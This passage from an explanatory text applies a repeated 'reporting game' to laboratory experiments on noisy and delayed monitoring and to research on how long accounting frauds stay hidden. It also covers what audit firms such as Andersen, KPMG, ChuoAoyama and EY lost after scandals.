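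Many of the lenient players seem to have followed tit-for-two-tats, a rule that punishes a partner only after two defections in a row. This rule has the advantage that the theory attributes to a strict standard of proof, because two defections in a row are stronger evidence than one that a partner means to defect. At an error rate of 1/8, a partner who means to cooperate appears to defect twice in a row with probability 1/64, while one who means to defect does so with probability 49/64. Two defections in a row are therefore 49 times as likely from a partner who means to defect as from one who means to cooperate, whereas a single defection is only seven times as likely.

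Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments, because a player can defect in every other round and usually escape punishment. Yet Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant share of players who did this. Each participant played only about ten partners, for an average of eight rounds each. A professional adviser would have much longer to discover that her clients always excuse one bad forecast.

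Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a public record of replications.

In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) found that showing players what their partners had meant to do also increased cooperation relative to a control condition, although errors still affected what the partners actually did. The equivalent for a forecaster would be checking what she knew when she wrote the forecast, rather than whether it came true.

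Noise can hinder cooperation even when it doesn't hide anyone's conduct. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) added randomness to the payoffs but let players see every past move exactly. Players learned to cooperate much more slowly. The equilibrium models leave out this effect because they assume everyone already understands what their actions are worth.

### Public and private signals

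*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) reports an experiment with 206 people at New York University that compared three kinds of information about a partner's moves. Some pairs saw each other's moves exactly. Others saw signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time. In some of these pairs both players saw both signals, and in the rest each player saw only the signal about the other. After each round, the chance of another was 0.9. Each player earned 42.2 points on average if both cooperated and 19.8 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 50.2 and the partner 11.8.

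In the last four games of each session, players cooperated 46 percent of the time with exact information, 58 percent with noisy public signals and 46 percent with noisy private ones. The difference between exact information and noisy public signals was statistically significant.

With these payoffs, the cooperation rate equals the share of the possible gains that players earn. Two players who stopped cooperating at the first bad signal would earn all the gains with exact information but only 37 percent with noisy public signals. The actual players earned more than 37 percent with noisy signals but much less than the full gains with exact information. Even with exact information, about a third of them defected in the first round, before their partners had done anything. Much of the lost cooperation therefore had causes other than monitoring errors.

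Noise did more harm in an earlier experiment that Aoyagi and colleagues mention, which two of the three ran. Cooperation fell steadily as the signal became noisier. The signal could not show which of the two players had defected. This might explain the difference, since players who cannot tell who cheated cannot punish the right person, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The result for private signals is harder to reconcile with the theory. If signals are private and their errors independent, as they were in this experiment, players can sustain cooperation only by randomising with carefully adjusted probabilities. Cavounidis and colleagues proved that none of these equilibria survives if players don't know exactly how patient the others are. The participants did know the chance of another round, so their behaviour doesn't contradict that theorem. But it seems unlikely that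 students were calculating the right probabilities. In the published version of the study, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that people limited the harm from noise by adopting more lenient and more complex strategies.

Cooperation is more fragile when partners change every round and nobody knows how a new partner treated the last one. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, several experiments found that only very small groups could sustain cooperation, although in theory larger ones could too. In *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2020) tested whether players would create the missing records by reporting their partners' choices, and most players did. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the reporting game, but its reports describe other people's conduct rather than facts that a receiver must act on.

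### Weaker evidence, milder punishment

Leniency protects honest people from false alarms, but it also weakens deterrence. In the reporting game, the less reliable the signals are, the larger the reporter's penalty for each bad one has to be.

A similar prediction applies to the New York experiment. In one simple equilibrium, each player cooperates less often after a bad signal than after a good one, by just enough to remove the other's reason to defect. With that experiment's payoffs, the gap in cooperation rates should be 29 percentage points if signals are exact and 37 points if they are wrong 10 percent of the time. Aoyagi and colleagues instead found that players reacted more strongly when signals were exact.

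Other experiments with private signals had similar results. Aoyagi and colleagues describe one by Matsushima and Toyama in which signals were right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. A defection raises the chance of a bad signal by 80 percentage points in the accurate version and by 20 in the other, so for the same temptation to defect, the response should be about four times as strong when signals are poor. Players instead responded more strongly to the accurate signals. In *Accuracy and retaliation in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2020) report more cautiously that players with poor signals did not tend to retaliate more. In a 2017 version, Kayaba and colleagues had written that players retaliated more when signals were accurate. Both versions contradict the equilibrium prediction that players retaliate more when signals are poor.

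People seem to treat a bad signal mainly as evidence about the other person. They discount weak evidence, which is sensible as inference but leaves too little deterrence. Models in which receivers learn about a reporter's type describe this response better than models in which receivers punish someone they know to be honest. If clients behave the same way, they will be most lenient with an adviser when checks are poor, which is when she most needs a strong deterrent.

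Clients may be less forgiving than the players in a prisoner's dilemma, however. A player who punishes a partner risks losing that partner's cooperation for the rest of the game. A client with plenty of other advisers loses little by dropping one, and so has less reason to excuse a bad forecast.

### When the information itself comes late

Most laboratory research on monitoring is about noise. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025), for instance, study the strategies people choose when noisy public signals are correlated. Few experiments vary delay, and those that do cover different parts of the theory.

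When players see each other's moves without error, faster reactions greatly increase cooperation. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which the median cooperation rate reached 90 percent when players could change their moves almost continuously, but was close to zero when they could change them only once. This agrees with the theory of accurate but delayed checks. However, the game had a fixed end, so in theory nobody should have cooperated at any speed.

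The more surprising prediction is that delay can help when signals are noisy. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) tested it in *Cooperative Institutions* with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. Each period lasted 0.15 seconds, and a game lasted 700 periods on average. Each player earned 15 points a period if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 and the other player earned nothing. A shared signal was bad a quarter of the time if both cooperated and half the time otherwise. Some players saw the signal continuously, while others saw it only at the end of each 15-second block of 100 periods.

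If players respond only to the shared signal, the formula for immediate checks limits them to an average of 15 − 5/(2 − 1) = 10 points each. Delay should allow much more. Suppose players cooperate until a block contains at least 37 bad signals, then defect for good. If both cooperate, the chance of such a block is about 0.5 percent. A single defection raises that chance by 0.09 percentage points, which is enough to deter defection because each player would lose nearly 9,000 points of expected future earnings if such a block occurred. Under this rule, each player averages about 14.6 points.

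In the experiment, delay instead reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from 56 percent, and average earnings by 1.25 points, from 9.9. Delay also lowered earnings in a pilot with 66 people and different payoffs. Some players could announce before each block how often they would cooperate and what signal total would change their behaviour. These announcements raised cooperation by 11 percentage points, but players with both announcements and delay still earned only about 10 points, well below 14.6.

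Delay seems to have reduced cooperation before any late signal arrived. Players with delayed information were less likely to start a game by cooperating, and once Evdokimov and Rahman accounted for the opening moves, the remaining effect of delay was not statistically significant. They suggest that slow feedback makes it harder to learn what kind of partner one has, so people are less willing to take a chance on cooperation. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and there were only three sessions in each treatment with delay. Impatience is not a good explanation, because a payoff 100 periods away still had 87 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

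Real cartels face a similar problem, since each member must find out whether the others are secretly cutting prices. Evdokimov and Rahman point to the Joint Executive Committee, a late nineteenth-century US railway cartel that published weekly statistics. Its members evidently preferred quick, noisy information to the benefits of waiting.

Bigoni and colleagues designed a market in which slower reactions could help two firms keep output low, but only up to a point. Each firm produced 3 or 4 units and saw only the market price. An extra unit lowered the price by 1, but random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.3 also moved it. On average, each firm earned 2 if both produced 3 units and nothing if both produced 4. If only one produced 4, it earned 4 on average and the other lost 1. Depending on the treatment, firms had to keep the same output for one, two or three periods, then saw all the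 prices from that stretch together. The chance of another stretch was 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74, respectively.

In theory, the firms can collude only when they fix their output for two periods at a time. If they fix it for one, they see only one price before choosing again, and that evidence is so poor that false alarms cancel the gains from colluding. If they fix it for three, a cheat profits for too long before the other firm can respond. In the experiment, students at Tilburg University chose low output 28, 24 and 23 percent of the time when output was fixed for one, two and three periods, and the differences were not statistically significant. An earlier version, *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Spagnolo and Potters, 2012), had reported that collusion survived players' learning only when output was fixed for two periods, but the 2019 paper finds no significant relationship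 between how long output is fixed and collusion when the players cannot talk.

The predicted pattern did appear when players could chat freely before each game. Collusion became more common with stretches of every length, and Bigoni and colleagues found significantly more of it with two-period stretches than with one or three. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that slower information can help. The design made that result more likely, however, because firms had to commit to their output as well as wait for news. An adviser can usually change her conduct while she waits. Chat also affected collusion much more than timing did, and newspaper readers and small investors rarely have a chance to agree in advance on how to judge a run of bad forecasts.

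## How long accounting fraud stays hidden

The players in these experiments waited minutes at most for late information, but investors who rely on an auditor may wait years. A company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them and signs an *audit opinion*, which states whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances. Investors and lenders act on that opinion straight away, but if the accounts are false, they may find out much later or not at all. The company pays its auditor, so an audit firm that refuses to sign risks losing the work. In the terms of the reporting game, v is what the audit firm earns in a year because investors trust its opinions, and g is what it gains by signing accounts it should have rejected.

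The truth often comes out through a restatement or an enforcement action. A *restatement* is a company's correction of its published accounts, whether the cause was an honest error or fraud. An *enforcement action* is a case that a regulator or prosecutor brings against a company, its managers or its auditor for breaking the reporting rules.

Accounting fraud doesn't match the reporting game exactly, because an auditor that signs false accounts may have been careless or deceived by the managers. Records of accounting fraud therefore show how long false accounts go undetected, but not how often the auditor knew they were false.

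### From the first false entry to discovery

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers and that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 22 percent lasted more than two years and 5 percent more than five.

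Most of these cases involve theft, for example through false invoices. Financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately misstates the organisation's accounts, made up 6 percent of cases. It lasted a median of 24 months, longer than any other kind. Frauds by owners and executives, who are usually best placed to falsify accounts, lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

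Some well-known frauds lasted longer. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) describes how Computer Associates, a US software company, overstated its revenue by more than $500 million between 1998 and 2000. The company kept its books open after the end of each quarter so that it could count later sales. The *New York Times* exposed the practice in April 2001, about three years after it began.

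### From discovery to a sanction

Investors sued Computer Associates ten months after the article appeared. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, published its first accounting enforcement release on the case after 998 days. News about the fraud and its consequences kept coming out until October 2010.

Karpoff and colleagues compiled histories of 1,099 SEC cases of financial misrepresentation and compared them with the databases that researchers use to date misconduct. The median recorded shareholder lawsuit came 23 days after the first public news of the misconduct. The median delay for restatements was 14 days in one database and 66 in another. For the SEC's accounting releases it was 991 days, or about 2.7 years. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff 2017) summarizes the published study, which covers 1,243 cases,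 and gives average delays of 109 to 1,008 days, depending on the database.

Dating discovery by the regulator's release overstates how long investors were unaware of a company's accounting problems. Share prices confirm that investors react to the first news. In 260 cases with both share prices and data from one restatement database, the price fell by an average of 16 percent on the day of the first revelation, compared with 7 percent on the day of the first restatement in the database.

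Investors may have to wait longer to learn about the auditor, because the first news usually concerns the company and it may take an investigation to establish whether the auditor ignored warning signs or fell for a clever deception. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 US enforcement actions that began between 1978 and 2002 and found that the enforcement period averaged more than 50 months. The first regulatory proceeding often comes much sooner, however. In three quarters of the cases in the 2014 study that involved a restatement or a shareholder lawsuit, it came within a year of that event.

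The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) assesses possible audit failures before deciding whether to investigate them. The average time to refer a case for that decision fell from over ten months to four in the latest year, according to *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's summary of the FRC's figures. Any investigation takes further time. The FRC has measured the timeliness of its enforcement work against a two-year target, according to International Accounting Bulletin. In July 2026 the FRC also introduced alternatives to a full investigation, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft describes as part of an effort to reach outcomes faster.

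### How many frauds nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. It also audited about a fifth of large listed US companies that year, and they all had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds before signing the accounts themselves. Journalists also searched these companies for the next scandal, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

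Dyck and colleagues compare 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They count only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny cannot have deterred these frauds. The method assumes that fraud was equally common in the two groups, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. The probability that a fraud comes to light in normal conditions is then

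q = (share of other companies with a revealed fraud) / (share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud).

Excluding clerical errors, the published totals imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) had to restate their accounts, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9 percent). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34. For frauds that auditors helped to reveal, the implied counts are only 7 and 14, which give a ratio of 0.29. Dyck and colleagues combine these two measures because new auditors were most likely to find this kind of misconduct. Their best estimate of the ratio is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. The ratio is higher for shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud (0.47) and for SEC accounting releases (0.52).

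The best estimate is that one fraud in three is detected. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large US companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10 percent of companies committing fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, previous research had put the figure between 10 and 18 percent. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies settled these lawsuits before a verdict, and restatements do not prove intent.

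The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they were, some of the extra revelations reflect extra fraud, and the true q is higher than 0.33. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of known or suspected fraud for 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients had more debt and belonged to somewhat different industries, but they did not show significantly more fraud on any measure. This supports the assumption, although four of the measures count only frauds that somebody eventually caught.

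Scrutiny surely did not expose every fraud at the former Andersen clients, although the estimate assumes it did. Any frauds it missed would make the true q lower than 0.33. The true q is also lower if the Enron scandal led people to look harder at every other company. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an upper bound.

The count also stops at the end of 2003, so a fraud that surfaced in 2005 would count as undetected. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, fewer frauds should have surfaced at former Andersen clients in the following years. From 2004 to 2006 the two groups had similar rates, which suggests that many of the extra frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden. But two of the three measures in this comparison include only about 50 cases each, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

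Karpoff, Lee and Martin made a much rougher estimate in 2008. The number of enforcement actions in their study was 40 percent of the number of companies that restated their accounts. If half of the restatements were innocent, regulators would have pursued about 80 percent of the rest. That calculation leaves out every fraud that never led to a restatement, so it provides little evidence of how many stay hidden.

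### Who finds the frauds

External auditors rarely uncover the frauds in the ACFE's survey. Tips led to the detection of 43 percent of cases. Employees provided 55 percent of those tips, and customers and suppliers provided most of the rest. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation, found 15 percent of cases, and external auditors found no more than 3 percent.

The survey includes many small organisations and petty thefts, but studies of large companies have similar findings. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators did more to expose them than investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward. Concern for their own reputation seemed to matter little,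 except among journalists covering large cases.

Federal filings identified what drew the SEC's attention in 371 of the enforcement actions that Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied. In 194 of these, the company itself disclosed an accounting irregularity, and in 33 the auditor had left. These figures show how the news became public, not who noticed the problem first. An employee's complaint may well have prompted some of the disclosures.

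In the reporting game, reports are checked on schedule, as a sales forecast is when the company publishes its sales figures. Whether an audit opinion gets checked more often depends on whether an insider decides to talk. The auditor has little incentive to look again, since finding an old fraud would show that its earlier opinions were wrong. A new auditor has no earlier opinions to defend, which is partly why Andersen's collapse, which forced its clients to change auditors, is useful to researchers.

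### What the known cases leave out

Figures for how long accounting frauds last come only from frauds that were detected. If a third of frauds are ever detected, and half of those are detected within two years, then only a sixth of all frauds are detected within two years. There is no median time to detection for all frauds, because most are never detected.

A fall in the median duration of known frauds is also hard to interpret. In the ACFE's surveys, the median fell from 18 months in 2016 to 12 in 2022 and has stayed there since. Organisations may have become quicker at catching fraud, but the median would also fall if investigators found fewer long-running frauds. The ACFE notes that its data do not cover all occupational fraud.

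Karpoff, Koester and colleagues cite research showing that a company's distance from SEC offices and the career concerns of SEC lawyers also influence which cases the agency pursues. Cases it investigates and then drops never become public. Dyck and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating how many frauds stay hidden, but their method cannot show how long those frauds last.

### The threshold for an auditor

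We can put these figures into the combined threshold for late checks that miss some lies. The lag T is 2 years, the median duration of financial statement fraud in the ACFE's survey, or about 4.7 years if investors blame the auditor only once the SEC has published an accounting release. We set q to 0.33, with a range of 0.24 to 0.45. As in the earlier examples, r is 0.1, which combines a 5 percent discount rate with a 5 percent yearly chance of leaving the business.

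The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the accounts are false and could profit from signing them every year. It further assumes that investors never blame an honest auditor whom managers have deceived, and that they lose all trust in a guilty auditor after one exposed fraud.

If a single discovery would expose every false opinion, and there is a probability q that it ever happens, the auditor stays honest if

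q·e^(−rT) ≥ g/(g + v).

If each yearly opinion instead has its own chance q of exposure, the left-hand side becomes e^(−rT)·q/(1 − δ(1 − q)), where the yearly δ is about 0.90. The table shows the largest gain from lying that the auditor would refuse, as a multiple of v.

| Detection probability q | One chance for all opinions, T = 2 | One chance for all opinions, T = 4.7 | Separate chance each year, T = 2 | Separate chance each year, T = 4.7 |
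|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

If a fraud has a single one-in-three chance of being discovered, after a two-year lag, an auditor that earns $1 million a year from being trusted would refuse payments of up to about $370,000 a year to sign false accounts. Discovering the same share of frauds immediately would raise that limit only to about $490,000, whereas discovering every fraud after two years would raise it to $4.5 million, so missed frauds lower the limit far more than delay does. Speed matters more if each opinion has its own chance of discovery. With a one-in-three chance and a lag of 4.7 years, the limit is 1.1 times the auditor's annual income from being trusted. Cutting the lag to two years raises it to 2.2 times that income, while catching every fraud without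 shortening the lag raises it only to 1.7 times.

The version with one chance of detection seems closer to an auditor with a single dishonest client. Dyck and colleagues estimate the chance that a company's fraud is ever discovered, and once it is, investigators are likely to go back through earlier accounts. An audit firm that signs false accounts for many clients gives investigators many separate chances to catch it.

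The two-year lag is probably somewhat too long, because a fraud can run for months before the auditor signs the first false accounts. A lag of one year would raise the limit in the single-chance case from 0.37 to 0.43. The assumption about who bears the loss matters more. If an audit firm had a hundred similar clients and could double its earnings from one of them by signing false accounts, it would gain only 1 percent of v, far below any limit in the table. But the partner in charge of that client may depend on it for most of their income, so for them the same bribe could easily exceed 37 percent of v.

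## What auditors lose when a fraud comes to light

The limits calculated for auditors rest on the assumption that investors lose all trust in a guilty auditor after one exposed fraud. Actual losses are usually smaller. An audit firm loses income when clients leave or pay it less, which they may do because investors have come to doubt any accounts the firm has signed. Researchers therefore count departing clients and measure changes in the share prices of the firm's other clients. The second method, called an *event study*, compares the change in a company's share price around a piece of news with the change expected from the overall market's movement. The difference is the *abnormal return*.

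The share prices of an audit firm's clients can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. When a company collapses, its shareholders can often sue the auditor, so a wealthy audit firm acts as a kind of insurance for them. A scandal that drains the firm's money makes this insurance less valuable, even if nobody thinks worse of its audits. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, cite two studies of Laventhol and Horwath, once the seventh-largest audit firm in the United States. Its clients' share prices fell when it went bankrupt, but the bankruptcy both damaged its reputation and left it unable to pay much to shareholders who sued. To separate the two effects, researchers look for scandals in countries where auditors have little to fear from lawsuits.

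### A German scandal with little threat of lawsuits

ComROAD made tracking devices for cars and trucks, and its shares traded on the Neuer Markt, a German market for young companies. The company was worth €1.2 billion at its peak, according to the Taipei Times (2002). Most of its sales were invented. ComROAD's *Preliminary findings from the special audit* (2002) attributes 63 percent of the company's revenue in 1998, 86 percent in 1999 and 97 percent in 2000 to a single customer in Hong Kong. The special auditors found no evidence that this customer ever existed. The company announced sales of €93.6 million for 2001, but the auditors could confirm only €1.3 million, according to ComROAD's *Findings of the special audit* (2002).

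The regular auditor was the German arm of KPMG, one of the largest international audit firms. For two years in a row, it had approved accounts in which more than half of the sales were to the invented customer. It resigned in February 2002, after ComROAD's managers could not give it the customer's address or telephone number, but it did not tell shareholders why. DW's *Comroad Scales Down Figures After Boss's Conviction* (2002) reports that the chief executive was sentenced that November for insider trading and financial manipulation.

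*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) tests its title question using the ComROAD scandal. German law has long protected auditors from shareholders' claims, so investors had little prospect of compensation from KPMG to lose. KPMG's other clients nevertheless had negative abnormal returns of 3 percent at events connected with ComROAD. The falls were larger at companies that probably needed a good audit more. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG that year, most of them small and recently listed, like ComROAD.

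The clients' shareholders bear the 3 percent loss, and KPMG loses nothing unless the clients respond. They have reason to, because a 3 percent fall costs the shareholders of a €500 million company €15 million, probably much more than a year's audit fee. Changing auditors is therefore worthwhile if it recovers even part of that loss.

Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have wanted to drop small, newly listed clients after the scandal because such companies are risky to audit. In that case the departures reflect KPMG's caution, and its reputation with clients may have suffered less than they suggest.

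The share prices may also reflect a wider loss of confidence. In the same month as ComROAD's announcements, the film licensing company Advanced Medien admitted that its reported 1999 profit of €1.3 million was really a loss of €11.1 million. Investors who became suspicious of young German companies in general would have sold shares in those whose accounts were hardest to judge. These companies most need a good audit, so general suspicion could produce part of the pattern Weber and colleagues found. Even so, the study is fairly good evidence that an auditor's reputation has value where lawsuits are a minor threat.

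### Arthur Andersen and the timing of bad news

Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million on October 16, 2001. A week later, its auditors at Arthur Andersen began destroying documents. Andersen publicly admitted the shredding on January 10, 2002, and was indicted for obstruction of justice on March 14 (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). By the end of August, the firm had stopped auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 partners and employees in the United States had gone.

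Economists disagree about why the share prices of Andersen's clients fell when the firm revealed the shredding. As Skinner and Srinivasan recount, Chaney and Philipich found the falls in 2002 and attributed them to Andersen's lost reputation. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues objected that other news on the same dates could explain them. Cahan and colleagues found in 2009 that the shares of Andersen's clients outside the United States also fell on news about Enron. This somewhat favours the reputation explanation, because foreign companies should be less sensitive to American business news.

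Clients' departures from Andersen are weak evidence about reputation. In a 2005 study that Skinner and Srinivasan cite, Barton found that 95 percent of the clients that left after Enron failed did so after Andersen was indicted. Under SEC rules, a conviction would bar Andersen from auditing public companies unless the agency made an exception, so even a client that thought Andersen's audits were excellent would have had to look for another firm.

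Andersen's earlier troubles had done it much less harm. In June 2001 it settled SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company that had to correct its earnings by $1.43 billion. The SEC found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports between 1992 and 1997. The penalty was a $7 million fine, a formal censure and a court order not to break the securities laws again. But Andersen had begun losing clients in 2000 and early 2001, before the problems in Enron's accounts became public. By then it faced large legal claims, including one over its audits of Sunbeam that it settled for $110 million, so clients may have worried about its finances as well as its audits.

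Andersen's audits also may not have been worse than its competitors'. *The auditing game* (Ehrmann and Prinz, 2023) cites a 2004 study by Eisenberg and Macey in which Andersen's clients restated their accounts about as often as clients of other large audit firms. Dyck and colleagues likewise found no significant sign that its clients were more fraudulent than other companies. If this is right, Andersen's collapse had more to do with the document shredding and the prosecution than with the average quality of its work. Other audit firms could have learned from it to avoid criminal charges without learning to audit more carefully.

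### Clients who waited for the regulator

Japan allows a cleaner test than Germany because investors in Japan almost never sued auditors. The cosmetics company Kanebo revealed an accounting fraud in 2004. It had left 14 poorly performing subsidiaries out of its results and overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Its auditor was ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PwC. Skinner and Srinivasan counted how many listed companies ChuoAoyama and its two successor firms audited as the scandal developed.

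| Year to March | Listed clients | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 471 | Kanebo reveals the fraud |
| 2006 | 469 | Prosecutors search ChuoAoyama and charge three of its auditors |
| 2007 | 362 | The regulator suspends ChuoAoyama for two months |
| 2008 | 75 | PwC closes the larger of the two successor firms |

Hardly any clients left in the first two years, even though the accused auditors admitted their part in the fraud and pleaded guilty in March 2006. The number of clients fell by 23 percent, but only after the regulator announced the suspension that May. Other large Japanese audit firms usually lost about 1 percent of their clients a year.

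Several details suggest that these clients left because they no longer trusted the firm. Large companies and those with good growth prospects were the most likely to leave. An audit firm is unlikely to turn such clients away, so the objection to the German study doesn't apply here. None of the clients that moved to an unrelated firm in 2006 kept an audit partner who had signed their previous accounts. By contrast, after PwC decided to close the larger successor firm in February 2007, between 27 and 54 percent of clients at each new firm kept a signing partner. Fear that the firm would close can't explain the earlier departures either, because no clients left between September 2006, when the suspension ended, and mid-December, when news of another client's accounting irregularities broke. In Murase, Numata and Takeda's *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, former ChuoAoyama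 clients that were more concerned about their reputations also tended to leave the larger successor.

However, the suspension also made it easier for clients to leave for good, apart from the bad news it spread. Japanese companies must have an auditor at all times, so many clients had to find a temporary one for July and August. PwC also announced that it would set up a smaller firm with higher standards, and moved a select group of clients there, including Sony and Toyota. Everyone else could infer from this what PwC thought of the old firm. Even so, about 300 clients came back after the suspension. Few audit scandals produce such clear signals, so most firms can probably expect to lose less than 23 percent.

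The share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients are harder to interpret. In three-day windows around each of 11 events in the scandal, Skinner and Srinivasan found an average abnormal return of −0.15 percent a day, which they consider modest evidence at best. The total loss over all the windows is as much as 5 percent, but the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 10 percent. Weighting the companies differently gives a total loss of about 2 percent. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) reports that announcements of poor audit quality significantly reduced the clients' share prices.

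The damage also spread to firms that had nothing to do with Kanebo. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* studies American companies whose auditors had Japanese affiliates, and finds that ChuoAoyama's failure reduced the prices of securities issued by the American clients of PwC and of its three largest competitors. If investors respond to one firm's failure by trusting all large audit firms less, an honest firm loses trust because of its competitors' mistakes and gains less from its own care.

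A scandal at KPMG in the United States shows a similar dependence on official action and publicity. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors there, inspects a sample of each large firm's audits every year. In 2014 it found deficiencies in 54 percent of the KPMG audits it inspected. From 2015 to 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, which gave its staff a chance to alter the audit files beforehand. An employee reported the leak internally in February 2017.

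*Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* (McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, 2020) compared KPMG's clients with those of its main competitors. Share prices showed no difference in April 2017, when KPMG announced that six people would leave over the affair, including the head of its US audit practice. KPMG's clients did worse than other companies only in January 2018, when prosecutors and the SEC brought charges.

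The later trial revealed the names of some clients whose inspections KPMG had compromised. These clients became more likely to leave in the two years after the scandal, but KPMG's clients in general did not. KPMG's audit fees did not change, but the named clients paid it less for other services, perhaps because it offered them discounts to stay.

The effects of publicity and of KPMG's conduct are hard to separate here, because the named clients were also the ones whose audits KPMG had tampered with. But those responsible included the partner in charge of audit quality for the whole US firm, so every client had some reason to worry.

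McKenna and colleagues also found that a group of banks among the named clients reported their expected loan losses less reliably after the scandal. They suggest that KPMG may have become more accommodating to keep these clients. The basic reporting game predicts this response because lost trust lowers v. A partial penalty can therefore make later dishonesty more likely.

### Wirecard from 2009 to 2026

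The German payments company Wirecard hired the audit firm EY in 2009. EY approved its accounts without reservation for about a decade, but refused to approve the next set in 2020. According to Baker McKenzie's *Unlimited liability for auditors in Germany* (2020), this refusal triggered Wirecard's insolvency. Wirecard, which had been worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion in cash did not exist.

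A review for the German parliament concluded in 2021 that EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances and missed signs of possible fraud. For several years EY had also failed to ask a bank in Singapore, where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums, for crucial information. A KPMG auditor who led a special investigation of Wirecard told parliament that his team had used standard auditing procedures. Ehrmann and Prinz point out that his testimony contradicts EY's claim that it could not have detected the fraud.

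EY lost several large audit clients, including Commerzbank, the fund manager DWS and the state development bank KfW. The Irish Times (2023) reported that EY had won no significant new ones since the scandal. Ehrmann and Prinz, however, cite a press report that EY's number of important audit clients rose in 2021. Both could be true if EY had won the new work before Wirecard collapsed, but then the rise would be weak evidence about its reputation afterwards.

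In 2023, nearly three years after the collapse, the German audit regulator banned EY from taking on new listed audit clients for two years. It also fined the firm €500,000 and fined five current and former employees. EY appealed but dropped the appeal in 2024. By then, according to The Irish Times, the regulator had concluded that EY's audits were at least negligent, and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent.

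That distinction matters more to EY than the fine, because Wirecard's administrator and former shareholders are claiming billions of euros, and German law caps EY's liability at €4 million without proof of intent. One person familiar with discussions at the firm said it was "rather pleased" with the result. After Wirecard's collapse, the German government proposed a limit of €16 million for audits of listed companies and no limit for gross negligence, according to Baker McKenzie. A law passed in 2021 increased liability for gross negligence.

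The investors' lawsuits have moved slowly. Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025) reports that a Bavarian court refused in February 2025 to settle the common questions about EY's liability in a single test case. The court held that the old law on test cases does not cover audit opinions. It did not rule on whether EY was at fault. The investors' lawyers said they would appeal. If the appeal fails, thousands of shareholders may have to sue individually, more than a decade after EY approved the first of the disputed accounts.

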